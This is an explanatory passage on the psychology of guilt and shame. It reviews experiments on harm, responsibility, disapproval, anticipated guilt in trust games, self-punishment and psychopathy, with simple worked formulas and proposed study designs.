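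After each round, the participant saw how strong the shock was and how many others had also made a mistake. The participant then divided ten tokens between themselves and the person due to get the shock. The others didn't know how much the participant gave. After the task, participants rated how guilty and ashamed they had felt in different situations. The researchers analysed data from 42 students.

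| Effect on the rating | Guilt | Shame |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger shock | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Greater share of the responsibility | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the strength of the shock affected guilt more than shame, while responsibility affected shame more than guilt. People who felt guiltier gave more tokens, and guilt's link with giving was about twice as strong as shame's. Zhu and colleagues think guilt evolved to limit harm to people we value, and shame to limit damage to our reputation.

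A simple formula predicted how much people gave:

tokens given = κ × (strength of the shock ÷ number of people who were wrong) + η

Here κ is how strongly a person responds to their share of the harm, and η is what they give regardless of that share. If κ is 2 and η is 1, someone who alone causes a shock of strength 4 gives 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 tokens. If all four players were wrong, the same person's share is 1, so they give 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. People seem to divide the harm among everyone who contributed to it. Giving was cheap in this experiment, since ten tokens were worth 5 yuan.

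These results favour harm as the main trigger of guilt, but responsibility also matters. They also show that people report guilt about an honest mistake in a game that nobody could reliably win. The evidence about disapproval is less direct. Zhu and colleagues treat responsibility as a sign of how badly others will think of someone, but responsibility is also part of what makes guilt appropriate. Being the only one to get an easy-looking task wrong is also embarrassing in itself. The ratings depended on people's memory and on what they mean by "guilt" and "shame". Someone who believes that guilt is about harm may give higher guilt ratings after stronger shocks for that reason alone.

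Gädeke and colleagues describe another experiment that separates harm from failure more clearly. Participants gave another person bad advice. They felt guilt if the person followed it and lost money, and shame if the person rejected it and lost nothing. The advice was bad in both cases, so looking incompetent was apparently enough for shame, while guilt followed when someone was harmed.

Disapproval can cause shame even in people who have done nothing wrong. In a 2018 study by Theresa Robertson, Daniel Sznycer and colleagues, people contributed money to a group and then learned whether the others wanted to keep them in it. Exclusion made people ashamed even if they had contributed as much as they could. An account based on disapproval should predict this result, but the result concerns shame rather than guilt.

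### Avoiding guilt in a trust game

Guilt can also affect choices before anyone gets hurt. Luke Chang and colleagues studied this in 2011 with a trust game, in which one player hands over money, the money grows, and the other player decides how much to return. The researchers used a formal model in which people cooperate because they expect to feel guilty otherwise, and scanned participants' brains while the participants decided whether to honour a partner's trust (summary quoted in Bownds, 2011, *guilt motivates cooperation*).

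The guilt penalty that Nguyen and colleagues gave their artificial hunters shows how such a model works. Suppose a player has 40 and thinks the partner expects 20 back. If guilt subtracts 1.5 from the player's payoff for each unit below that expectation, returning nothing is worth 40 − 1.5 × 20 = 10 and returning 20 is worth 20, so the player returns 20. If guilt subtracts only 0.5 per unit, returning nothing is worth 30, so the player keeps everything.

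When participants behaved as the guilt model predicted, several brain regions were more active, including the insula, which is involved in many unpleasant feelings. When they maximised their own earnings, regions associated with reward were more active. These results support the idea that people weigh anticipated guilt against money.

It is less clear what they were trying to avoid. If people cared only about how much the partner ended up with, the partner's expectations wouldn't matter. Disappointment is a kind of harm, but a disappointed partner is also likely to think badly of whoever let them down. Researchers could separate harm from disapproval by hiding from the partner that the other player had a choice. A player trying to avoid harm should still return the money, because the partner would still be disappointed to receive too little, while a player trying to avoid disapproval should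 return less.

### Guilt in private and self-punishment

In *The voice of conscience*, participants made mistakes that hurt an anonymous partner and could then take on some of the partner's pain. They took on more when only they had made a mistake than when both they and the partner had. An anonymous partner can't easily retaliate or damage anyone's reputation, so the result suggests that participants were responding to the harm and their responsibility for it rather than to fear of consequences. But they knew that the researchers could see their choices, and they could have imagined what the partner thought of them.

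Self-punishment is more puzzling because it doesn't help the victim. Rob Nelissen and Marcel Zeelenberg found in 2009 that people who felt guilty tended to penalize themselves only if they had no way to compensate the person they had let down. In 2011, Brock Bastian and colleagues had students write about a time they had treated someone badly. These students then kept a hand in ice water longer than students who had written about an everyday event, and their guilt fell more than that of students who put a hand in warm water.

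Concern for the victim can explain why people who feel guilty make amends, but not why they hold a hand in ice water. One explanation is past punishment. A child who has misbehaved may dread the scolding for hours and then find that everything is fine once it is over. Suppose the dread is worth −1 at each of five moments, or −5 in total. If a punishment worth −2 ends the dread after the first moment, the total is only −3, so the child learns to get the punishment over with. An adult who learned this as a child might punish themselves even if no one else is going to.

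Byrnes tentatively suggested another explanation, based on disapproval, which is that people forgive an offender who has suffered. In a later experiment by Nelissen, guilty participants gave themselves stronger electric shocks when their victim was present. This is easier to explain if self-punishment is a way to show remorse. But Bastian's students had no victim in the room, so self-punishment doesn't require an audience. The students may have imagined one, or they may have thought they deserved to suffer, as the view that guilt requires moral thought would suggest. None of these experiments rules out either possibility.

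### What psychopathy can reveal

People with psychopathy are callous, often break rules and show little remorse. They seem to offer a good test of theories of guilt, because we can ask what else is missing in people who lack it. Eysenck's theory predicts that they learn poorly from punishment, and Blair's predicts that they respond weakly to other people's distress.

Both predictions have support. Gao and colleagues note that many studies have found poor fear conditioning in psychopathic adults. They also cite studies in which the amygdala, a brain region important for learning fear, responded weakly to fearful faces in boys with callous traits. Sterzer describes both problems as possible results of a poorly functioning amygdala. If one fault causes both, we can't tell from a group of people with psychopathy which problem removes their guilt.

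Both theories rely on conditioning. A child who finds a victim's crying very unpleasant but can't connect it with hitting will not learn to stop hitting. Poor conditioning therefore impairs Blair's kind of learning as well as Eysenck's, so finding it in psychopathy doesn't favour either theory.

A weak response to distress in someone who reacts normally to threats would be more informative. Blair and colleagues reported in 1997 that people with psychopathy sweated less than a control group when they saw pictures of people in distress, but about as much when they saw threatening pictures. This favours Blair's account, but reacting to a threatening picture is not the same as learning from punishment.

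Studies could better compare the two theories by finding people with only one of the problems. If someone learns normally from punishment but doesn't mind others' distress, Eysenck's theory predicts that they will feel guilty about whatever their parents punished, while Blair's predicts that they will feel little guilt about hurting people. For a fearless person who hates to see others suffer, Eysenck's theory predicts little guilt, while Blair's predicts guilt about hurting people. Kochanska's fearless children come closest to this second case, and some of them developed a conscience, but her team did not select them for their response to distress.

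Researchers would also have to avoid treating all offenders alike. Sterzer points out that some antisocial people have an unusually active amygdala, and that their aggression may come from anxiety. Averaging them with fearless offenders could hide what is missing in each group.

### How people learned to feel guilty

Brain scans are a limited substitute for people's reports of their own feelings. Yu, Koban and colleagues, in *A Generalizable Multivariate Brain Pattern for Interpersonal Guilt*, identified a pattern of brain activity related to guilt. Gädeke and colleagues found this pattern, on average, in their lottery experiment when participants' choices had led to a bad result for the partner. But people with more of the pattern did not have larger drops in happiness (the correlation was −0.06), so it is a poor measure of how guilty one person feels compared with another. Activity in the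 insula alone is even less specific to guilt, since Zhu and colleagues list sadness, disgust and shame among the states that involve it.

Even a perfect measure of guilt would not show how someone came to feel it. Two adults who scrape a parked car could have the same feeling and the same brain activity, even if one learned the guilt from years of scoldings and the other from seeing people upset about their broken belongings. The experiments on adults show what triggers guilt now, but a person may respond strongly to harm because, as a child, they were punished most for harmful acts.

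To find out how guilt is learned, researchers would have to control the learning. They could teach children three made-up rules for a game, one through mild scolding, one by showing that breaking the rule upsets another player, and one through the disapproval of an older child they admire. Each child would later break each rule in private, without these consequences, and have a chance to make amends. Repeating the test would show which kind of guilt fades once the consequences stop. Aronfreed and Reber did something similar with scolding and forbidden toys, but they measured whether the boys gave in to temptation, and the boys had no one to apologize to.
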